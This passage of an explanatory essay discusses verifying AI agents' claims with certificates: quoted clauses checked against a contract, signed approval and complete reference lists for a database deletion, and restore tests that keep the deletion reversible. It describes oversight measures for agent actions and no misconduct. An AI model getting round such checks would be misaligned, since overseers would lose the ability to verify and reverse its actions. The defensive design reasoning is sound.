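The two-colouring problem is unusual in that both answers have a short certificate. For many practical questions, only one answer does. A connection log can show that someone uses a database, but not that nobody will need it next year, because that depends on what people will want, which they may not know yet.

If a model summarises a contract and quotes the clauses it relied on, a short program can confirm that every quotation appears in the contract, but not that the summary includes everything important. The model could list every clause with a reason for including or omitting it, and the program could check that the list is complete, but someone would still have to judge the reasons.

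An agent can at least supply certificates for parts of its claim about a deletion. A digital signature can show that the database's owner approved this exact request, and a checker can verify it without trusting the agent that delivered it. The owner may still have signed believing that the database was a copy. If a list of every program that refers to the database is complete, a checker can use it to confirm that none is running. Neither the signature nor the list shows that the deletion is wanted.

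It is easier to certify that the deletion can be undone. A restore test can do this without anyone knowing why the database should be deleted or whether the agent understood the request. If the restored copy is complete and the agent can't change or delete the backup, the owner can reverse the deletion for as long as the company keeps the backup.
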